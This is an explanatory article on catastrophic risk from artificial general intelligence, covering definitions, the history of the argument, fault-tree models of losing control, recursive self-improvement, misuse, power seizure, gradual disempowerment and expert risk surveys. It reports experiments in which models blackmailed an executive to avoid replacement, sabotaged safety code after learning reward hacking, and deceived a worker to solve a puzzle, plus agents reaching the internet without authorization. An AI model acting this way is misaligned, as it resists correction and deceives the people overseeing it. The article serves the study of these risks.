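# Global Catastrophic Risk from Artificial General Intelligence and the Case for Monitoring Its Development

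## What is artificial general intelligence, and what counts as a global catastrophe?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, usually at or above human level. Since the 1960s, some scientists and philosophers have held that such a machine could help solve humanity's worst problems or cause a catastrophe as large as human extinction. If the outcome depends on who builds AGI and how they build it, it would be useful to know both. Several researchers have therefore proposed monitoring AGI development, which means collecting this information systematically. Engineers also use "monitoring" for a different activity, watching a finished model's output while people use it.

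### Narrow, general and superhuman

Most AI is narrow, meaning that it works within one field or on one set of tasks. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, a computer that could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. The survey uses a definition of AGI from Ben Goertzel, a researcher in the field, which requires the ability to pursue a variety of goals and carry out a variety of tasks in a variety of contexts. A system could meet this definition with only mediocre ability, though people who use the term mostly presume high ability.

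Human-level AI has intelligence comparable to a person's, but it need not work the way a person's mind does. Chess programs, for example, search by brute force and beat grandmasters, who play by intuition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field.

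Other definitions of AGI set different thresholds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires a system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. OpenAI writes of systems "generally smarter than humans", though its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) reports further definitions from a September 2025 roundtable of about 80 officials, researchers and people from industry. One speaker described AGI as labour equivalent to millions of programmers, their number limited only by computing power. Another defined it as a system that could "automate the process of automation" by speeding up AI research itself.

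These definitions can classify the same system differently. Suppose a system writes well, programs well and solves mathematical problems that defeat most professionals, but loses track when asked to keep a small shop's accounts for a month. It probably meets Goertzel's definition, since it does many things in many settings. Whether it meets Everitt and colleagues' definition depends on which tasks are included and how much weight bookkeeping carries against mathematics. It fails the labour definition because no employer could leave it to do a job unsupervised. It might meet the research definition if its users could divide AI research into short problems and combine the answers themselves. The roundtable's speakers expected advanced abilities to arrive this unevenly, so there may never be a date on which everyone agrees that AGI exists.

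How AGI is defined affects which projects belong on a list of AGI projects. Fitzgerald and colleagues count brain emulations, which are computer versions of biological brains, as AGI, although some other work treats them separately. They also adopt Goertzel's description of the AGI community as a "fuzzy set". Eric Drexler, as cited by Everitt and colleagues, argues that AGI need not be a single agent with goals. In his view, a research process in which AI tools do more and more of the work of developing AI could become superhumanly intelligent without containing such an agent. If he is right, an observer who looks only for a particular machine could miss this kind of AGI.

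### Catastrophe, global and existential

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that does severe harm worldwide, up to and including human extinction. The usual examples are nuclear war, pandemics and the impact of a large asteroid. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of damage so lasting that humanity never recovers its prospects. The two categories only partly overlap. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt within a few generations. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might count as existential even if most people stayed alive.

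Harm from AGI could in principle fall anywhere on this range. Fitzgerald and colleagues mention that whoever controls the machine might use it to seize power, and that people might fail to control it at all. Everitt and colleagues add lesser harms, such as social manipulation and new kinds of warfare. So "catastrophe" in this debate does not always mean extinction, and an estimate for one should not be used for the other.

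In *The future of humanity*, Bostrom (2009) argues that the greatest existential risks come from human activity, since humans have already survived tens of thousands of years of volcanoes and meteors. We have no comparable record to reassure us about a technology that nobody has yet built.

Four more terms come up often. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. It matters more as systems grow more capable because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, when two agents in the same environment have incompatible goals, the more intelligent one usually prevails. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Open weights are a model's learned parameters, published by its developer so that anyone can run or alter the model. Open-source code, which the older literature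 discusses more, is the program and need not include the learned parameters. A frontier developer is a company or other organization that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day.

### The two-sided claim from 1965 to 2017

The pessimistic half of the claim is slightly older. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" and, at some stage, to take control. The optimistic half came from I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the war. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

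Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". The argument also assumes that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. This does not follow from the definition, and later critics have challenged it.

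Good also concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage nearly always drop that condition. He also found a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998, at the age of 82, for an award ceremony, where nobody read it out. In it, Good says he now suspects that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He did not withdraw his argument about machines designing machines.

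Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems and at the time its chief scientist, brought the worry to general readers in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He acknowledged that intelligent robots, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could bring benefits ranging from cures for most diseases to much longer lives, but he feared that all three could replicate themselves and escape control. He thought that the computing power for an intelligent robot might exist by 2030. Joy proposed relinquishment, which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research, and made an early case for monitoring as the means of enforcing such a ban. Atomic tests leave detectable radioactivity, but commercial research looks much the same whether it is harmless or not. He therefore called for inspections modeled on biological weapons control, on a scale never yet tried, and for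 ways to protect company secrets during them.

Joy also reports that his friend Danny Hillis, who had built supercomputers, told him the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. That answer fits neither half of the claim.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006 draft; published by Oxford University Press in 2008) that people underestimate both the good and the harm that AI could do. He thought this was because the word "intelligence" makes them think of the gap between Einstein and an ordinary person, when the relevant gap is between humans and other animals. In his account, things would go wrong through honest error. A civil engineer can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons because she has chosen a design she understands, but researchers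 who combine working algorithms without understanding the whole might sincerely and wrongly believe that their AI will be friendly. He thought their ignorance would be survivable as long as they knew they were ignorant. On this view, the builders' good intentions reveal little about the danger, so mission statements are a poor way to judge projects.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became the standard statement of the case. Brundage (2015), reviewing it in *Futures*, judged it more rigorous and comprehensive than the earlier literature. In an earlier paper, Bostrom had left the choice of a superintelligence's first motivations to its designers and asked whether society should speed up or slow down its development. According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, he argues in the book that even minor mistakes in those motivations could be catastrophic, and he calls for international control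 over AGI research, perhaps under the United Nations.

None of this is strong evidence. Turing himself admitted to having "no very convincing arguments of a positive nature". Burden et al. (2023) cite this remark when they describe thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative. Yudkowsky, writing in 2006, could find no major works to cite. The later authors also read the earlier ones, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent findings would be. Throughout, some dissenters thought that AGI would never outsmart humanity, and others thought that it was too remote to merit attention.

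*A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), closely follows the classic claim that AGI could help solve the world's problems or cause major catastrophe, possibly extinction. It identifies 45 projects that were trying to build AGI. Earlier surveys had covered the technical side of selected examples, but Baum tried to list every active project and record facts relevant to ethics, risk and policy. GCRI repeated the survey in 2020. A list of projects cannot show whether the claim is true, but it lets readers ask about particular organisations what Good and Bostrom could ask only about hypothetical ones.

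### Where AI stands at the end of 2026

Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2018 that every existing AI could achieve goals only within a rather narrow domain. This is no longer true. The leading models of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, are general-purpose systems, and they are within four points of each other on a widely used index of test results. Whether AGI has arrived now depends partly on how it is defined. One can credibly say that it has if the definition requires only breadth, but not if it requires doing the whole of a human worker's job. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, wrote on 19 November that AI capable of all remote work, or superintelligent AI researchers, might arrive within a year if trends continue, though they might not.

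### What there is to monitor

Someone monitoring AGI development can try to find out who is building AGI, how they are designing it, and how far they have progressed. GCRI's surveys record seven attributes of each project, but these cover the three questions very unevenly.

They are strongest on who is building AGI. Four of the seven attributes cover this: the type of institution, the country or countries, any military connections, and the size of the project. Much of this information is public, and two researchers who looked up the same project would mostly write down the same thing.

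The surveys record each project's stated goals, its engagement with safety, and whether it publishes its code. A full account of a system's design would also cover how the developer trains it, what the training rewards, and what would let people correct or stop it. The surveys rely mostly on the builders' own descriptions, which Fitzgerald and colleagues warn against accepting uncritically. For example, most of the corporate projects do not list profit among their goals. Future designs are also hard to predict. Good guessed that advanced AI would rest on large artificial neural networks, which is true of today's models, but he declined to guess about later systems because he expected machines to be designing them by then.

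The surveys provide the least information about progress. A project's capacity to build AGI depends on its talent, money, computing power and management, which projects often keep private. It also depends on whether the project's technical approach can work, which experts dispute. Fitzgerald and colleagues left the assessment of capacity to future work and used project size as a rough proxy, cautioning that it might be misleading.

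## How could artificial general intelligence cause a global catastrophe?

Researchers describe four main routes from AGI to a global catastrophe. People might lose control of a system with harmful goals. Someone might deliberately use AI to do harm, for example with a biological weapon or an attack on computer networks. Whoever controls AGI might use it to seize power. Finally, institutions might come to depend on AI so heavily that people gradually lose their influence, without any attack or coup. These routes have different causes, so a measure that blocks one may leave another open. For instance, perfectly obedient AI would remove the danger of lost control, but it would also be very useful to a dictator.

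### Losing control of a system with harmful goals

*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016; published in a journal in 2017) sets out this route as a fault tree. Engineers draw such trees for nuclear power plants, putting the accident at the top and working down through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

A catastrophe could begin with people building a "seed AI", a system that can improve itself or create more intelligent successors. Repeated improvement, called a takeoff, could lead to superintelligence. The superintelligence could then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for enough superiority to dominate the world, and use it in a way that causes a catastrophe, even without any hostility toward people. Steve Omohundro, whom Barrett and Baum cite, argues that even the goal of playing chess well could be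 unsafe, because an AI might take the world's resources to play better chess.

Six conditions must all hold for this to happen. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities because they think many of the values are too uncertain. The numbers in this table are invented only to show how the arithmetic works. Each is the probability that a condition holds if all the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Invented probability | Running product |
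|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Someone builds a seed AI | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Containment fails | 0.5 | 0.36 |
| Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Nothing deters the AI from acting unsafely | 0.7 | 0.08 |

The result is about 8%. If better safety research halved the chance that human attempts fail, from 0.4 to 0.2, the result would be about 4%. Halving any other number would have the same effect, so deciding where to put effort also requires knowing which conditions people can change and what it would take to change them.

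People decide whether to build a seed AI, even though they cannot change whether superintelligence is possible. Barrett and Baum suggest review boards that could stop risky projects or advise funders to drop them, much as the US health department reviews dangerous biomedical research. They acknowledge that a national board might lack authority over projects abroad and might miss secret ones.

Developers can try to contain a superintelligence by limiting the takeoff itself or by restricting what the system can do, for example by building one that only answers questions. Other AI systems might also enforce these limits. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts most preventive measures early in the sequence and calls for developers to halt before their models reach dangerous levels of automated research.

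Safety research focuses mainly on an AGI's goals, and Barrett and Baum find two schools of thought on how to make them safe. One seeks a mathematical proof before launch that the goals will be safe, or will at least stay the same as the system improves. The other wants trainers to shape the goals during takeoff through reward and punishment, somewhat as parents do with children. Either approach could fail because nobody tries it, the theory is wrong, the code contains an error, or an adversary interferes.

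People have much less influence over the last two conditions. Some writers think a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative by itself, but others strongly disagree. Bostrom argues that nothing could deter an AI with a decisive strategic advantage. If he is right, the 0.7 should be 1, and the result rises from 8% to almost 12%.

The failures can also share a cause, such as a hard takeoff, which unlike a soft one is too fast for people to intervene. Suppose that the two kinds of takeoff are equally likely, that containment fails in 20% of soft takeoffs and 80% of hard ones, and that attempts at safe goals fail in 20% of soft takeoffs and 60% of hard ones. The average failure rates are 0.5 and 0.4, as in the table. But most containment failures happen in hard takeoffs, where the goals are also more likely to be unsafe, and multiplying six separately estimated averages ignores this.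 Once containment has failed, the chance of unsafe goals is 0.52 rather than 0.4, and the final result is more than 10%.

Barrett and Baum are also unsure how the tree should be structured. Safe goals might require good work both before launch and during takeoff, or either might be enough. If each kind of work has an independent 40% chance of failing, the chance of unsafe goals is 16% when either is enough and 64% when both are necessary. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the final result is 3% in the first case and 13% in the second.

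The model also assumes, for the sake of analysis, that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe. For readers who think it is, the relevant figure is the running product in the third row of the table, 36%.

### Baum's assessment of language models, and what has changed

Barrett and Baum wrote about hypothetical machines. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) examined how close real systems had come to them. He drew on earlier theory for six capabilities that might allow AI to take over: increasing its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology, and producing economic value. He added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic, but warned that the seven might be neither necessary nor sufficient. In his simplified model, the risk is the probability that AI could take over,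 multiplied by the probability that a catastrophe follows if it could.

Baum found traces of all six capabilities in the models of the time and large gaps in most of them. Strategizing was the weakest. GPT-4, then a leading model, struggled to write a sentence that still made sense with its words in reverse order. It did better at manipulation. In one test, a model reportedly claimed to have a vision impairment so that a human worker would solve an online puzzle for it. Baum thought the probability that these models could take over was low, "perhaps very low". He saw no need for drastic measures yet but recommended monitoring the seven characteristics for warning signs.

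Several of them have since changed. In 2024, Baum wrote that it would be much more worrying if existing language models were doing most of the leading research on language models. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI systems completed 26% of its internal research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. This self-reported share is still not most of the work, but it is a large change in the direction Baum described.

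He also thought that language models were useful to human hackers but could not run operations by themselves. Models have since come closer to doing so. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) mentions a 2026 incident in which about 1,200 of OpenAI's internal agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, reached the internet without authorization.

The economic evidence is mixed. Baum described the developers' business models as tenuous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites revenue growth of around threefold a year, although outside investors still pay for much of the spending. It also cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, which is a long way from an economy that could run without people.

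Baum's low estimate was for the models of 2024 and does not cover those of late 2026. However, the changes since then do not show that today's models could take over. Baum thought strategizing was probably the most important capability, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reports that models still have limitations on long, complex tasks.

### Can AI keep improving itself?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build even better ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that this loop can run through a whole research organization, with human staff, AI agents, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) requires each system to help produce a successor that can make a comparable improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources, and these gains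 must continue from system to system. AI helping with research is therefore not enough to show that such a loop exists.

CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, held a workshop on the automation of AI research in July 2025 and describes two opposed views. Some observers expect the research to become fully automated and to accelerate rapidly, making AI harder to understand and control. Others see AI research assistants as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

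Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Cunningham and colleagues disagree, because good ideas might become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in outside inputs, such as more researchers or more chips. In the simple version of their model, the answer depends on three quantities:

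- *r*, the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1% of growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less computing to reach a given capability.
- *e*, the growth in effective research effort for each 1% of growth in AI capabilities.
- *c*, the growth in AI capabilities for each 1% of growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Acceleration sustains itself if *r* × *e* × *c* is greater than 1. If the product is less than 1, growth slows unless people keep adding inputs.

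Cunningham and colleagues set *r* at 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They set *c* at about 6.5, using a scale derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results. For acceleration to sustain itself, *e* must then be at least 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means a one-point rise in the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the actual figure has been about 9% since the launch of coding agents. The product of *r*, *c* and *e* is then about 0.6, too low for self-sustaining acceleration, though they think it has been rising.

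The margin is small. The analysis also cites an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year when the whole process of building a model is counted. Using tenfold instead of threefold, with nothing else changed, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the loop would already exceed. However, research effort may be growing faster than the analysis assumes, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. Developers publish almost nothing about how they divide their research spending, so outsiders cannot settle the question.

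Bottlenecks could also cut an acceleration short. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts that process's computing to a tenth, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and no further improvement to that process can bring it below 50. Shortages of chips, data or human judgment could have a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, since AI might improve quickly at optimizing algorithms but much more slowly at other work. A takeover would probably require more than good algorithms.

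One direct test found little self-improvement. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, used a contest in which people try to train a small language model as fast as possible. People had made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% took about 16 hours of human work. METR gave six AI models this optimized version and up to $10,000 each to spend. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions. But people had presumably already found most of the easy gains, so the test may be a poor guide to how AI models would do on newer research problems.

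In a paper of 28 September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, made the case for taking an explosion in AI capabilities seriously. They argue that only thousands of people do frontier research, but developers can copy an AI researcher and run the copies in parallel, which could add the equivalent of millions more. According to GovAI, they think preliminary evidence suggests that this loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, could overcome diminishing returns and the slowdown from tasks that are hard to automate. Stan reports that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing months-long research projects by mid-2028.

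The same researchers accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion, as InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports. They mostly consider what full automation would do, whereas Cunningham and colleagues estimate the strength of the loop today, so both papers could be right. The current estimate of 0.6 depends heavily on a few uncertain inputs, so I would not take it as a reason to stop monitoring.

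An acceleration may leave less time to correct mistakes. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic acknowledges that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. The September paper proposes limiting the speed of capabilities growth, conducting research on isolated networks, and monitoring high-stakes experiments with the option of shutting them down.

### Experiments on misaligned behavior

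The fault tree includes a failure to make AI's goals safe. Early evidence that this might happen was hard to interpret. Baum cites a 2022 study in which language models produced text about avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, but the models might have been repeating patterns from their training data. More recent experiments examine models' actions as well as their text.

*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), a study from Anthropic, tested 16 models from several developers in a simulated company. Each model had a harmless business goal and access to the company's email, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. The researchers had designed the situation to leave few other ways to avoid replacement, and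 they knew of no such case in real use. The models may also have recognized that they were being tested, but this offers little reassurance, because Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 55% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, compared with about 7% of those where it stated that it was being tested.

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave harmfully on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the assistant did not mention to the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Most of the trained model's answers were still normal. The effect disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security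 class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered.

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025). They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating was possible. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved on other tasks, and in 12% of trials it sabotaged code for a safety research project. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented most of this other misbehavior. Because the researchers supplied the information about cheating, the experiment does not show how often this would happen without it.

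All three experiments used models that developers have since replaced. The results make it harder to believe that models acquire safe goals automatically, and the last two suggest that developers can reduce the problem if they find its cause. None of the experiments tested whether a model could defeat serious containment, which the fault tree also requires for a catastrophe.

### Deliberate misuse

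People could cause a catastrophe by misusing an AI that has no goals of its own. In such a scenario, a developer builds a model that can give real help with an attack, such as one using a biological weapon or one on critical infrastructure. Someone who wants to cause mass harm gets access to the model and bypasses any safeguards. With its help, the attacker does better than they could have with a search engine and a few textbooks. They then carry out the rest of the plan, and defenses fail to keep the damage local.

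A developer can start by testing a model for dangerous abilities and leaving out or restricting them. It can then control access, refuse harmful requests and watch for suspicious use. These later safeguards mostly disappear if the model has open weights, since users can remove them and nobody can recall the copies. An attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and suppliers or the police may notice the attempt. Disease surveillance, vaccines and backup systems can limit the harm even after an attack has begun.

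The September 2026 paper lists AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure among the dangers of rapid progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds new weapons of mass destruction. Existing systems provide some evidence of danger, as Baum cites work in which language models provided information on synthesizing chemical weapons. This does not show that a model could cause a catastrophe, because an attacker needs more than information.

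A contagious pathogen can spread around the world without further effort from the attacker. To cause a global catastrophe, a cyberattack would probably have to disable many separate systems, or one on which many others depend, and keep them disabled long enough for people to run out of food, water or medicine. Defenders can also use the same AI to find and repair weaknesses. It is therefore much easier to imagine a serious cyberattack than a globally catastrophic one.

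For this route, a list of AGI projects is of limited use unless it also covers who can access their models. Even if a developer is careful and well-intentioned, a stranger with a copy of its model might be dangerous.

### Seizure of power by whoever controls AGI

In this scenario, the AI does what its controllers want, and the danger comes from their goals. A company, a government or a small group within one gains a large enough lead in AI capabilities to have a decisive advantage over its rivals. Its leaders decide to use that advantage to take or keep power illegitimately, and the AI carries out their orders. Courts, legislatures, armed forces and other countries fail to stop them. For the result to be existential, the new regime must also last.

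Coups and dictatorships ordinarily need the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to shoot, officials can leak documents, and engineers can resign. If AI systems did most of their work, a ruler would need far fewer people to cooperate, which could make it easier to seize or hold power.

An intelligence explosion would increase the danger by turning a modest lead into a decisive one. The September 2026 paper warns that such a lead could erode checks and balances between states and companies and among branches of government. According to GovAI, the paper also warns that the mere prospect of a decisive lead could provoke international conflict. Such a conflict could cause a global catastrophe before anyone had seized power.

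Outsiders have the best chance of stopping a group from seizing power through AI while the group's lead in AI is still small. Auditors inside a company could find out who can give orders to its most capable systems and whether anyone can do so alone. Developers could train AI to refuse unlawful orders, although a person with full control of the system might be able to remove that training. Legislatures, courts and citizens could use capable AI of their own to detect and contest abuses. Once a regime controls the police, the army and most of the economy through AI, its opponents have few of these options left.

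Alignment research aimed only at obedience can make this route more dangerous. Whether it does depends on whom the system obeys and what it will refuse to do, and both are determined by an AGI project's design as much as by its ownership.

### Gradual loss of human influence

The last route has no clear moment of failure. In Baum's version, firms and governments first give AI systems small jobs. When the results are good, they hand over more, including parts of finance, industry, infrastructure and defense. After a while, people can no longer remove the AI without causing serious failures and suffering. The systems eventually run and maintain themselves, and they keep producing whatever their goals require, even when this no longer benefits people. Because the economy no longer depends on humans, they lose the resources they need to survive.

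People could lose control to AI without anyone deciding that they should, because each step can be reasonable for the person who takes it. For example, a port might replace its schedulers with AI because a neighboring port has done so and now unloads ships faster. If it refused, it would lose its customers. Ten years later, nobody there would know how to schedule ships by hand, and the shipping companies' systems would communicate only with other AI.

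The best time to intervene is early, while organizations can still easily return to working without AI. A port could keep trained staff and run without AI for a few days each year. Regulators could require human approval for certain decisions, or forbid some uses in critical infrastructure. But human approval offers little protection if the person has no time to understand the decision and no practical alternative to accepting it. Competition also discourages all of these measures, since an organization that pays for human backup may have rivals that don't.

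Baum attributes this kind of scenario mainly to Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, and the support for it is mostly theoretical. The survey of executives suggests that most firms had seen little effect from AI by 2026. Even heavy dependence on AI need not end in catastrophe, since people already depend on electricity without losing control of it. A catastrophe would also require that the automated systems stop serving human interests and that nobody can correct them. It is hard to know how likely that is.

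This would also be hard to foresee by monitoring AGI projects alone, because the relevant facts include which hospitals, banks and armies use AI, what decisions they leave to it, and whether they could still manage without it.

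## How likely is a catastrophe, and could the benefits justify the risk?

The typical researcher who publishes on AI puts the chance that it will cause human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10%. Forecasters with strong track records have given much lower figures, and some people who build AI much higher ones. Even an accurate figure would not settle whether to build AGI, since people might accept some risk in exchange for cures, wealth or protection from other dangers.

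### Surveys of researchers and forecasters

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), had 2,778 respondents. It included a question on how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered the version with no deadline, giving a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers.

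The latest survey, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 but collected its answers in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* notes that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower.

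AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received responses from about 10% of them. If the nonrespondents' average estimate would have been 5%, a hypothetical figure, the mean for everyone invited would be about 6%. But nonrespondents might equally have been more worried than those who replied. The sample probably also has too few researchers from frontier developers, which now publish less at the venues AI Impacts recruits from.

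The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament in 2022 and published the results in 2023. The tournament recruited 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 80 experts on particular risks. They made forecasts, argued with each other for months and then forecast again. The superforecasters' final median probability of extinction caused by AI was about an eighth of the AI specialists' median.

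| Who answered, and when | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no deadline | 5% |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| FRI's AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| FRI's superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 0.38% |
| FRI's AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
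| FRI's superforecasters, 2022 | The same | 2.13% |

Both of FRI's groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. They gave less than a 10% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so that July. This error is a reason to put less weight on the lowest figures in the table, although people can misjudge the speed of progress and still be right about the danger.

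FRI now also runs a standing panel, which it asked in late spring 2026 about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least 10% of the world's population. Bloomberg considers FRI's polling the best attempt it knows of to forecast such events. According to Insider.gr's account of the Bloomberg article, Bloomberg concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone, but that the chances remain worryingly high.

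Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are just as unsettled. AI Impacts asks about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2047 in the 2023 survey and by 2042 in the December 2024 survey. But when AI Impacts asked in the latest survey when it would be possible to automate every occupation, the answer was 2098. A machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts does not know why the two answers are 56 years apart.

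FRI's 2026 panel defined AGI differently, as AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that even the collapse of civilization would not imply extinction. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a much lower threshold when it asked more than 270 experts about an AI disaster in the next five years that would kill over a million people or cost over $100 billion. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts gave this a 10% chance if developers and governments add no further safeguards. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so this 10% is hardly comparable to the 10%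 from AI Impacts.

Estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was greater than 10%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports his estimate alongside two others. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

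Estimates of the risk also depend on who answers. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's mean estimate before the talks was 50.5%, about three times the mean in the 2023 AI Impacts survey. People who attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and the organizers had also changed the survey's wording slightly. In the survey itself, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending only on the wording.

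Repetition can make a number look better supported than it is. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10% to the AI Impacts question. The models had probably absorbed the published surveys during training, so their answers add no new evidence.

These figures are judgments, not measured frequencies. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, but there is no comparable record of AGI projects. Nobody can check the forecasts in the usual way either, by seeing whether events that a forecaster rates at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models, called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according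 to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). The surveys are good evidence that many informed people take the danger seriously, but they give little reason to prefer an estimate of 10% to one of 2% or 30%.

### The sceptics' case

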